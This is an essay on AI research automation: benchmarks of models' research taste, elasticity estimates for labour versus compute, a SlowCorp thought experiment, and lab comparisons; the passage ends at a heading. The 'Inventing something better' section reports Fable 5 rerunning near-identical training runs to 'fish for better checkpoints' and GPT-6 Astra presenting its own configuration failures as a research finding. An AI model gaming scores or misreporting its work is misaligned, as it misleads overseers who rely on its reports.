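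The right answer can come from hindsight instead of a panel. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes a test in which Claude models saw a research project up to the point where the human researcher took a detour, and proposed the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the project turned out, then judged whose step was better. Claude Opus 4.7 beat the human half the time, and Mythos 60% of the time. But if the test used only moments when the human went wrong, a second researcher of equal skill should also beat the human more than half the time, because the test selected for poor steps.

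*TastyBench* used citations to test AI models' research taste. Mahajan and his co-authors ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly other papers cited them. They then showed AI models two of the ideas at a time, without the results, and asked which project to pursue. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting the ranking, even when asked directly about citations. No people took the test, so it can't show whether the models were worse than researchers. Every paper had at least 20 citations, so the models never had to recognise an idea that would fail, which is how taste saves the most compute. The models are also a year old.

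### Why the format matters

Frontier models also did badly when tested on management research in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026). The researchers rewrote 120 recent papers as short pitches, leaving out the methods and results, and asked models to sort them into four tiers by the standing of the journal that had published each one. Eleven frontier models were right 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

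Human experts weren't much better. The 48 journal editors and board members put 36.2% of pitches in the right tier on average, and their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time on pitches where one tier got the most votes. A panel of 174 doctoral students and postdocs did about as well by majority vote, at 40.8%. Neither seniority nor familiarity with the topic predicted who would be right. One expert placed all eight of their pitches correctly. If every expert had a 36.2% chance of placing each pitch correctly, a perfect score would turn up in only about one such study in 70, so this person may have had unusually good taste or may have recognised the papers.

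The models' low score came largely from how they used the four tiers. Six of the eleven never put a pitch in the bottom tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in a single tier. When Gong and colleagues instead asked the models which of two pitches had appeared in the better journal, three of the frontier models were right between 74% and 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A lab choosing experiments mostly needs to know which ideas are better than others, so comparing pairs is the more relevant test. The models clearly had some taste by that measure, at least as management journals define it.

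### Inventing something better

Researchers also have to come up with ideas, and models look weaker at this. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and asked them to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. Owen and Bye compared the results with a method in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

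On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement. That fell to 15% after Owen and Bye allowed for slower training and left out gains that fell outside the task, and even the remaining improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A research leader who believed the write-ups could have used a lot of compute to scale up a method that had only scored well by luck.

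Newer models had probably read the paper during training, but they also fell short of its result. GPT-6 Astra rebuilt part of the method and got the highest score of any model. Fable 5.1 tried to build it too, but gave up after several failed experiments. It takes good tactical taste to work out whether failures like these come from a bad idea or from faulty code, and Fable 5.1 blamed the idea even though it apparently knew that the method worked.

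This was a harsh comparison, because researchers publish the ideas that work. The people who invented this method may have tried many others first, and most researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time might not match it either. Owen and Bye also used only one paper. The result shows that these models can't reliably invent a good new method within that budget, but it doesn't show how far they are behind a typical researcher.

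Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it gave models its own staff's work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), models suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

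Newer models still have this problem. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would give them little reason to look beyond their first idea.

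More compute doesn't necessarily get an agent past a poor first idea. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) ran the same research agent several times on the same task and found that the runs often levelled off at very different scores, with gaps that remained even after much more computing. Each run had settled into what Papailiopoulos calls an "idea basin", in which the agent kept trying similar solutions.

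The remedy was to split the agent into several copies at regular intervals. Each copy kept the files but started with an empty conversation, and the agent carried on from whichever copy scored highest. Across 13 tasks, this raised the average score by 66% over a single run and by 44% over the best of several separate runs, with total compute held equal. The scores are on an adjusted scale, so a 66% gain doesn't mean 66% more discoveries. The gain came from getting the same model to consider other ideas, which is much the same benefit a lab gets from a researcher with better taste.

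### Checkable results and expert opinion

Opus 5 could be as good as experts on P-Zero's tasks and still fail to predict what safety researchers prefer. On a task with a checkable answer, a model that disagrees with the experts gets credit if it is right, but in *TASTE* any disagreement counts as wrong because the researcher's preference is the only correct answer. Developers can also train models far more easily on checkable tasks, because a computer can mark the answers.

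Most of the daily work in AI research is closer to the checkable tasks. A small experiment shows within days whether a change improved the model, so an AI that predicted such results as well as an expert would save a lab a lot of compute. If P-Zero's result holds up, this kind of taste may already be getting less scarce. But the choices that matter most in the elite view, such as which approach deserves a year's work and most of the chips, are more like the ones in *TASTE*. People have to make them long before anyone can check the answer, and the ten safety researchers at first agreed on only about half the pairs.

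Choosing is also easier than inventing. A test like *TASTE* supplies two reasonable proposals, so a random guess is right half the time. A researcher with no proposals to choose from has to come up with a good idea when most possible ideas are bad, then build it without serious mistakes and admit when it doesn't work. A lab could avoid some of these difficulties by having people propose ideas and models rank them, although the models would need to rate their own suggestions as strictly as any others.

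Training may improve models' choices with fairly little data and compute. Gong and colleagues trained a small model on 4,479 management pitches, each labelled with the tier of the journal that published the paper. The model then put 59.2% of the test pitches in the right tier, well above both the frontier models and the experts' majority vote. But it had learned what journals accept, which may not be what advances the field. A frontier lab's records of its own experiments would presumably be better training material, because they include the ideas that failed.

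## Whether more labour can make up for scarce compute

A researcher who chooses better experiments learns more from the same chips, so good judgement can make up for some missing compute. Ordinary engineering can too, such as finding a bug before a run starts, stopping a hopeless experiment early or rewriting slow code. As AI takes over research tasks, a lab could have ten or a thousand times as much labour as it has now, but about the same number of chips. How much faster its research would then go depends on how long the extra labour could keep producing such savings.

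### A formula that allows for a ceiling

Economists describe trade-offs like this with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters at the start. With γ at 0.5, 1% more compute adds as much as 1% more labour. When the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), the same form as Greenblatt's.

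Suppose the weights are equal and a lab gets ten times the labour but no more chips. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and the pace becomes 1/(0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8 times what it was. Extra labour shrinks only the second term in the denominator, so the pace can never exceed 1/0.5, or twice what it was.

| σ | Pace with 10× the labour | With 100× | With 1,000× | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
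| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 0.71 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | no ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 266× | no ceiling |

If σ is below 1, extra labour can only speed up progress to a certain point, but that limit may be too far away to matter. With ten times the labour, it makes little difference whether σ is 0.83 or 1. With a thousand times the labour, progress is about three times as fast with a σ of 1 as with a σ of 0.83.

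The effect of more labour also depends on the weight given to compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up 59% to 75% of what frontier labs spend on research. If compute has a weight of two thirds, ten times the labour makes progress only 2.2 times as fast at a σ of 1, and 1.4 times as fast at 0.5. This weighting changes Ho and Whitfill's conclusion even at a σ of 1, where there is no ceiling on what extra labour can add, because it cuts their estimates of the returns to AI labour by a factor of three, to below the level at which AI research could keep accelerating without more chips.

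### Two answers from the same four labs

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from what labs bought. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a lab that wants to keep its costs down uses more compute per employee, and the size of that change depends on how easily compute can replace people. In their model,

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If σ is 1 and the price of compute relative to wages falls by 1%, compute per employee rises by about 1%, and the lab divides its budget as before. If σ is 2, compute per employee rises by about 2%. If the lab needs people and compute in fixed proportions, σ is 0 and compute per employee doesn't change.

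The data consist of 27 observations, each for one lab in one year, and cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Whitfill and Wu took wages from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts where they could, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. For the price of compute, they used the rental price of the chips each lab was probably using. Their headcounts include operations and product staff. They had almost no data on experiment compute, only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year.

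On these data, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and compute per employee had risen by far more than the price had fallen. With equal weights on labour and compute, a σ of 2.58 means that ten times the labour with the same compute makes progress about 4.6 times as fast, and that adding more labour can keep speeding it up without limit.

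But training runs were also growing. If a lab has to test ideas on models nearly as large as the one it plans to release, each test takes more compute as those models grow, so a fixed amount of compute allows fewer of these near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced experiment compute with experiment compute divided by training compute, and this time estimated σ at −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding labour without adding experiments achieves nothing.

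The same purchases can give both answers. Suppose that over a few years the price of compute falls to a quarter of what it was, while a lab's wages and headcount stay the same and its experiment compute grows 16-fold. Since 16 is the square of 4, σ is 2. But if the lab's training runs also grew 16-fold, a near-frontier experiment now costs four times as much (16 times the compute at a quarter of the price), and the lab still runs as many of them per employee as before. It didn't replace the more expensive experiments with people, so by this measure σ is 0.

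It's hard to know which estimate to believe. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely, which counts against the higher figure. The lower figure also has a serious problem. Whitfill and Wu assume that experiment compute is always a third of training compute, which implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Once they control for training compute, the only variation left to explain is in headcount, which includes people who do no research.

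The higher figure is also less certain than its standard error suggests. It fell to 1.49 using only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices. At 0.89, labour and compute are just barely complements in the baseline, and with equal weights the ceiling would still be about 325 times today's pace. The near-frontier estimate stayed close to zero or below it in every check.

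The two estimates also can't show what much faster workers would do. Whitfill and Wu treat all employees as identical, and no lab could have hired people who think 50 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is still unclear whether experiments need more compute as training compute grows.

Forecasters have to choose an elasticity anyway, and they don't always mean the same thing by it. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83. But this elasticity describes how well different research tasks can replace one another, and therefore how far AI workers can make up for a shortage of human ones. In Tadepalli's simulations, learning its exact value would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether AI progress could keep accelerating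 without more chips or people. The model leaves out experiment compute, so this result doesn't show that the compute bottleneck is unimportant.

### Why AI research may differ from manufacturing

With so little data from AI labs, people who expect a compute bottleneck have borrowed estimates from other industries. One study of American manufacturing estimated the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. If labour and compute are given equal weight, that estimate implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now, however many AI researchers a lab had. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson of Forethought calculates that economists' estimates as a whole imply ceilings of between about 2 and 100 times today's pace. He thinks most of these are too low for AI research.

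He argues in part that the estimates come from places where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. AI could change that ratio by a factor of thousands or millions, and nobody has tested the formula over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a precise ceiling, but the true ceiling could be lower than the formula implies as well as higher.

The estimates also tend to be higher over longer periods. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that businesses can't make good use of a sudden influx of labour at first, but later invent methods that suit it. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, so the long-run figure, which is close to 1, might apply almost at once. But some of that reorganisation would require experiments. A lab that wants to rely on smaller test runs has to train some large models to find out which results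 carry over to them.

Davidson also points out that studies of factories measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, who compared a company where every researcher is as good as the median employee with one where they are all as good as the top employee. Their median guess was that the second would make progress six times as fast. Better judgement can raise the limit that compute sets on progress, because learning twice as much from each experiment is much like having twice the experiment compute. But this gain is limited too, since even someone who chose experiments perfectly could get no more than one success from each.

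He also argues that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A lab can therefore run more experiments during a software boom even if it buys no new chips.

This works only if a lab can keep learning from models of a given ability. If it has to experiment near the frontier, and uses every efficiency gain to improve its best model, the number of useful experiments stays the same. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, also says a key point of dispute is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI compute for a decade, so the world can now run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago. He argues that if these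 experiments were the bottleneck, progress should have slowed, but it hasn't.

The reply has two weaknesses. A lab that spends a hundred times as much on its largest run can also spend a hundred times as much on experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments at the leading labs may not have fallen. The number of researchers also grew greatly over that decade, which could have hidden a slowdown.

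Davidson finds a ceiling below ten times today's pace implausible. He imagines trillions of superintelligent researchers working in a lab, where they could shrink experiments, stop them early, speed up every piece of software and come up with much better ideas. A washing-machine factory offers far fewer such opportunities. However, Forethought interviewed five researchers, and most of their estimates of the speed-up were below tenfold, even with 900 times the labour. They were imagining copies of existing staff and might have given higher figures for superintelligent ones, but their answers don't support the view that a low ceiling is implausible.

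He adds that a lab needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments, such as better training data or better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps). Having several possible routes does make a hard ceiling less likely. But Epoch AI thinks much of the efficiency gain measured in the past may have come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scale, and a lab with a fixed number of chips couldn't count on many more gains of that kind.

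Davidson ultimately estimates that σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute 100,000-fold in less than a year. He also says that the choice of σ within this range matters little until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. That seems to understate its importance, since in the table above the difference is already threefold when labour has grown a thousandfold.

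### Three companies with the same compute

Ryan Greenblatt, with help from Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, takes a different approach in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*. Few people have any feeling for what a lab with superhuman speed could do, so he asks them to imagine a slower lab first. The post compares three imaginary companies:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
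|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median for a frontier lab | Mostly typical, with some of the world's best | All equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

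NormalCorp is a future frontier lab, and AutomatedCorp is the same lab after AI has taken over all its research. AutomatedCorp's AI workers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in one calendar year. To them the chips seem 50 times slower, so the table gives them 200,000 chips for 50 years instead of 10 million for one year.

Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves, which would make its progress at least ten times as fast. He argues that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should speed up progress by at least as much, and his best guess is 20 times.

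*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* deliberately makes the increases in staff unequal. NormalCorp has five times as many workers as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many as NormalCorp, because extra workers probably add less as a company grows. With a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the smaller increase and 0.3 for the larger one, each increase multiplies effective labour by a little over three. One commenter on LessWrong still thought a factor of 10 was more likely than 20, because so much research would be difficult to divide up and manage.

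Greenblatt argues that the two steps should be alike because nothing about human researchers suggests that faster thinking stops helping at their level. He imagines aliens who think 50 times as slowly as we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. To them, a company like NormalCorp would look as impossibly fast as AutomatedCorp does to us. They would be wrong to conclude that such speed would be useless because compute was the bottleneck.

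The constant-elasticity formula makes it possible to check how much this argument assumes. Leaving quality aside, each step multiplies labour by about 160, or 50 for speed times a little over three for numbers. If compute and labour have equal weights at NormalCorp, the results are:

| σ | NormalCorp's pace relative to SlowCorp's | AutomatedCorp's pace relative to NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80× | 2× |
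| 0.83 | 23× | 7× |
| 1 | 13× | 13× |
| 2 | 3.4× | 47× |

The two steps match only when σ is 1. Greenblatt's guess that NormalCorp is *at least* ten times as fast as SlowCorp fits every row but the last, so we can't tell from it alone whether AutomatedCorp would be 2 or 13 times as fast as NormalCorp.

The thought experiment is still useful because it gives people who expect a low ceiling a specific prediction to defend. At a σ of 0.5, SlowCorp would achieve in its week what NormalCorp achieves in about four and a half days, despite having 50 times as many chips. Someone who thinks 800 competent people with 500 million chips would do better than that has a reason to think σ is higher.

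### Labs built around the people they have

People who expect a low ceiling can also question whether NormalCorp is in the middle, where extra labour and extra compute both help. Labs buy both inputs, and they presumably stop hiring when spending the money on chips would help more. A farm with the right amount of water for its land would lose most of its wheat with a hundredth of the water, but gain little from a hundred times more. Greenblatt gives this example himself, along with two reasons to doubt that it applies. Labs can choose how many people they employ, but they can't hire people who think faster, so they haven't matched human speed to their chips. The compute used in AI research has also grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012 without researchers becoming the only bottleneck.

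A commenter answered that the number of near-frontier experiments hadn't grown with the compute, because each one now needed more compute too. The same choice between counting raw compute and counting near-frontier experiments reversed Whitfill and Wu's estimate. If raw compute is the useful input, labs have done well with very different ratios of labour to compute, which is strong evidence that labour can easily substitute for compute. If near-frontier experiments are the useful input, the ratio may have changed much less, and history provides little evidence about what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold.

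Another commenter objected that today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips. With 625,000 chips per researcher, SlowCorp's staff would hardly know how to use them all, and a normal training run wouldn't finish in the week they have. The industry had years to adapt as compute grew. If it had developed with staff like SlowCorp's from the start, it would have automated far more of its searches for good settings and designed training runs to finish in a day. Readers who imagine SlowCorp using today's methods will therefore underestimate what such a lab could do.

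I think this is right, and it weakens the inference considerably. AutomatedCorp would also start with methods designed for a different ratio, but it has 50 years of working time to change them. So part of SlowCorp's slowness comes from a poor fit between people and methods. NormalCorp doesn't have that problem, so avoiding it gives AutomatedCorp no advantage over NormalCorp. If the poor fit made SlowCorp twice as slow, a guess of 10 for the first step would support only a guess of 5 for the second. The commenter couldn't say how large the effect was, because nobody knows what an industry that had developed under SlowCorp's constraints would look like.

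The thought experiment also assumes that using more chips produces a result proportionally faster. Greenblatt supposes that a job that would take 50,000 chips five years of AutomatedCorp's time can run on 2.5 million chips in a tenth of a year. A commenter doubted that ten times the chips could make a training run ten times as fast, because moving data would slow it down. If the commenter is right, AutomatedCorp's workers would sometimes wait what felt like years for one result, even with enough total compute.

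A lab might avoid some of the waiting by working on smaller models. Greenblatt suggests that AutomatedCorp could aim for training runs of about 10^25 calculations, perhaps a thousandth of the largest it could otherwise run. He estimates that this would set the lab back by a little over four years' worth of algorithmic progress, which it would make up in about two and a half months at 20 times the normal pace. Davidson's argument about experiments needing less compute would then apply too, because the target would no longer grow with every gain in efficiency. The plan fails if the next important methods don't work on models that small. Commenters doubted, for example, that experiments on models the size of GPT-2 could have led to today's reasoning models.

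### Losing the best researchers

SlowCorp and AutomatedCorp also differ from NormalCorp in the quality of their researchers. SlowCorp has no one better than NormalCorp's median researcher, though its own median researcher is just as good. AutomatedCorp's median researcher is outstanding, but its best are only about as good as NormalCorp's. If a lab's pace depends mainly on its best people, losing them slows SlowCorp a great deal, while a better median may do little to speed up AutomatedCorp.

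The AI Futures Project's estimate of a fourfold gap in research taste between top and median researchers suggests how large this effect is. If one top researcher chooses every experiment at NormalCorp and a median researcher chooses them at SlowCorp, that difference alone makes SlowCorp four times slower. AutomatedCorp's choices, meanwhile, are no better than NormalCorp's. If NormalCorp is ten times as fast as SlowCorp overall, only a factor of 2.5 comes from the speed and number of its researchers. If AutomatedCorp's advantage in speed and numbers has the same effect, it would be about 2.5 times as fast as NormalCorp, not 10 or 20 times.

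The result is very different if all of NormalCorp's researchers choose their own experiments and have equal shares of the chips. Their average taste is then only about 11% above the median, so SlowCorp loses little by having no outstanding people. AutomatedCorp gains a factor of about 3.6, because everyone there chooses experiments as well as the best. So people who think a few researchers set the pace have the strongest reason to reject Greenblatt's symmetry, even though they also value top-quality judgement most.

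Greenblatt accepts that the two changes in quality are unequal. He could have made them match by making SlowCorp's best researcher as good as NormalCorp's median one, and AutomatedCorp's best researcher better than any human. He chose not to because people have even less intuition about what superhuman researchers could do. With that change, AutomatedCorp would gain from better judgement even if one person chose all the experiments. But the speed-up would then depend on AI judging experiments better than the best people do, which is a much stronger assumption than that AI can work quickly in large numbers.

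### An experiment large enough to tell

Labs could measure some of this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much each group improves its software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying the amount of labour as well, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is for a lab to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

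The managers' answers would help set the weights in the formula but would be of little use for estimating σ. With equal weights and the same chips, doubling the labour makes progress 1.33 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 1.41 times if it is 1, and 1.46 times if it is 2. Nobody can estimate the pace of research that precisely. With a hundred times the labour, progress would be about 2, 10 or 30 times as fast, differences large enough to detect with even a crude measurement.

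AI agents make a test on that scale possible for the first time, since a lab can give one team a hundred times as many agents as another without hiring anyone. But most groups could run it only on small models, where nobody disputes that labour can replace a good deal of compute. To find out whether it can do so near the frontier, someone would have to repeat the test with frontier-sized training runs, and only a few companies have the chips for that.

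## What happened at labs with different mixes of talent and compute

Nobody has run that experiment near the frontier, but since 2023 companies have tried very different mixes of researchers and chips. Meta already had the chips and used high pay to recruit researchers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, built one of the world's largest chip clusters before it was two years old. DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have skilled teams and much less compute. Several well-known researchers left OpenAI to found their own companies.

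Comparing the labs' results requires a measure they don't control. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models independently, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In the version released on 27 October 2026, 60% of the index comes from tests with private questions or held-out answers, which companies can't easily train their models on. The figures for people and compute are much rougher, and come mostly from press reports, outside analysts and the companies themselves.

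| Lab | Founded | People | Compute | Best index score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2021 | Thousands | $6.8 billion of cloud compute in 2025 | 58 |
| OpenAI | 2015 | Thousands | $16.3 billion cloud bill in 2025 | 57 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | June 2025 | 50 to 100 chosen researchers, thousands of other staff | $72 billion of capital investment in 2025, for all of Meta | 50 or less |
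| xAI, now SpaceXAI | 2023 | 12 founders, over 1,000 staff by 2025 | About 200,000 chips by early 2025 | 50 or less |
| Moonshot AI | 2023 | A few hundred | Not public | 46 |
| DeepSeek | 2023 | About 200 in early 2025 | Perhaps 50,000 chips in early 2025 | 32 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | February 2025 | About 30 at launch | Paid for from $2 billion raised in 2025 | 31 |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | About 20 in early 2025 | Paid for from $3 billion raised by April 2025 | No model listed |

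Artificial Analysis gave no total scores for Meta or SpaceXAI. But Anthropic and OpenAI had the top five models, and a Google model came sixth with a score of 50, so neither Meta nor SpaceXAI can have scored higher than that.

The labs' ranking follows compute only loosely. Anthropic tied with OpenAI on less than half the cloud spending, and Meta ranked below both, although its investment across all its products exceeded their combined cloud spending. But the top two labs each spend billions of dollars a year on compute, and the newest and smallest companies are far below them.

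### Meta buys researchers

Meta had plenty of chips before it had a good model. Its Llama 4 models of April 2025 did so badly that the company reportedly discussed abandoning the largest one, according to Epoch AI. If chips were all that mattered, Meta should already have been close to the leading labs.

That summer Meta hired dozens of researchers from its competitors. At least five of the roughly twenty people whom OpenAI had named as foundational contributors to o1 moved to Meta, including Shengjia Zhao, who became the new lab's chief scientist. This is about as direct a test of the elite view as the industry has provided, because about a quarter of the core group behind a major advance moved from one lab to another. If those people set the pace, Meta should have risen quickly and OpenAI should have slowed down.

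Meta did rise, though not very quickly. The new lab released its first model in April 2026, ten months after Zuckerberg set it up, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that by July an updated version scored 51 on the index, against 59 for OpenAI's best model. In October Meta announced larger models in *Muse Wonder* (2026). They came first on one of the nine tests in the new index but were outside the top five overall. Meta has done better with cheap models. Its *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) reports that Muse Ember matches the best score of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, at about a third of the cost.

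OpenAI shows no lasting damage from losing those five people. More than a year later, it was one point from the top of the index. It might have scored higher if they had stayed, and most of the o1 group didn't go to Meta. Still, they were apparently not very hard for OpenAI to replace, even though they could help a struggling lab so much. One explanation is that they brought Meta methods that their former colleagues at OpenAI already knew.

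Even Meta's improvement may owe less to the hires than it seems. That same year, the company also brought in new managers, started over on its models and got more chips. Meta describes Muse Wonder as the next step on a "scaling ladder" that began with Muse Spark, which suggests that part of the later gain came from training larger models.

### xAI builds first

xAI had its first 100,000 chips running in Memphis in the summer of 2024, after 122 days of construction, and doubled the number within about three months. In July 2025, two years after Musk announced the company, its Grok 4 took first place on the index. That was a striking success for the view that compute sets the pace. The company had hired good researchers, but so had many others that got nowhere near first place.

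xAI's lead didn't last. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) puts Grok 4.3, from April 2026, 25 points behind Anthropic's best model. Half of xAI's twelve founders had left by February, so the fall fits the view that top researchers set the pace. The recovery fits that view much less well, because Grok 4.6 was within two points of first place by August, though none of the founders were reported to have returned.

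SpaceXAI then seems to have slipped again. It trained Grok 4.7 from a larger base model and for longer, but the model scored 38% on a test of long command-line tasks, compared with 58% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to SpaceXAI's own figures in *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). Four days after the release, Musk set the company a goal of joining the industry's leaders within six months, according to IT之家's *马斯克秀SpaceXAI公司AI算力，目标6个月跻身行业领先* (2026).

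SpaceX's trouble with its chips is good evidence that ordinary engineering matters. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX couldn't get its first cluster to work well with its other data centres, because of delays in the connections and mismatched chips. Anthropic rents this cluster for $1.25 billion a month, which over a year would be more than twice what it spent on all its cloud compute in 2025.

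SpaceX's AI team was reportedly getting 11% of its chips' theoretical speed, while its competitors got 40%. At those rates, 220,000 of its chips do about as much training as 60,000 of theirs. Better engineers could therefore have been worth more to the company than another 200,000 chips. Epoch AI also thinks Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so the company may have wasted compute in other ways besides leaving chips idle.

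### Skilled teams with fewer chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. In April 2026 Epoch AI concluded that clever methods probably couldn't make up for a gap that large.

DeepSeek's R1 is the usual example of a small lab keeping up with the leaders on less compute. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train and guesses, speculatively, that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. A lab could save that much compute by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the output of their models.

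A smaller lab could take the lead only by inventing something. A shortage of chips pushes it to look for ways to use less compute, and its cheaper training runs make unusual ideas less risky to try. But a large lab can run more experiments, pay more for researchers, and get more from ideas like the Transformer, whose advantage grows with scale. Epoch AI points out that modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. This is weaker evidence for compute than it looks, because those companies had many of the best researchers as well as the most chips, and the original Transformer needed only eight chips.

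Research teams can copy new methods quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to matching Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, knowing little more than the outline of its design. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's reasoning method about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. But large labs can copy small ones too, especially when the small ones publish their models. Even a company that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leaders would make further progress in that time.

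Training on a stronger model's answers, loosely called distillation, helps followers more than leaders, because leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. DeepSeek has trained other models on examples from its own model, R1. One with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 94% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%. On a harder competition test, one with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29%, far below R1's 80%. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

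A lab with a tenth of a rival's training compute and equally good methods should be about seven and a half months behind. This estimate assumes that both labs' training compute grows fourfold a year and that software gets ten times as efficient each year, which is Epoch AI's best guess. Together, these make effective compute grow 40-fold a year. With Epoch AI's low and high estimates of software progress, the delay is between five and thirteen months. A lab that lags by less than that is making up for having less compute, whether by skill or by copying.

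The actual lags are roughly this size or shorter. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek's V4 Pro (April 2026) scored about 150 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) scored about 155, so DeepSeek was probably more than four months behind, though the error ranges overlap. On the other index, the best Chinese models were six points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third, a point ahead of a Claude model less than three months old.

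The gap grew when the tests changed. On the previous version of the index, the best model whose developer publishes its weights, or plans to, was 3 points behind the leader. On the October version, the best such model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46 and was 12 points behind. The best models from DeepSeek and Zhipu scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Haiku model. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first on one coding test, with 67%. But on a new test of scientific work in the same kind of environment, it scored 34%, compared with 63% for OpenAI's best model.

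This pattern fits Epoch AI's warning that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers targeted and worse on others. Harder tests can also widen the gaps between models' scores even if no one cheated or tuned models for the old tests. Either way, the old index probably overstated how well the Chinese labs' methods replaced compute.

People who emphasize compute can point out that no Chinese model was in first place in April, July or October. Moonshot came within a few points of the lead with a few hundred staff, which people who emphasize talent can cite in response, but their argument is weaker because Moonshot's compute isn't public.

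### Famous researchers start again

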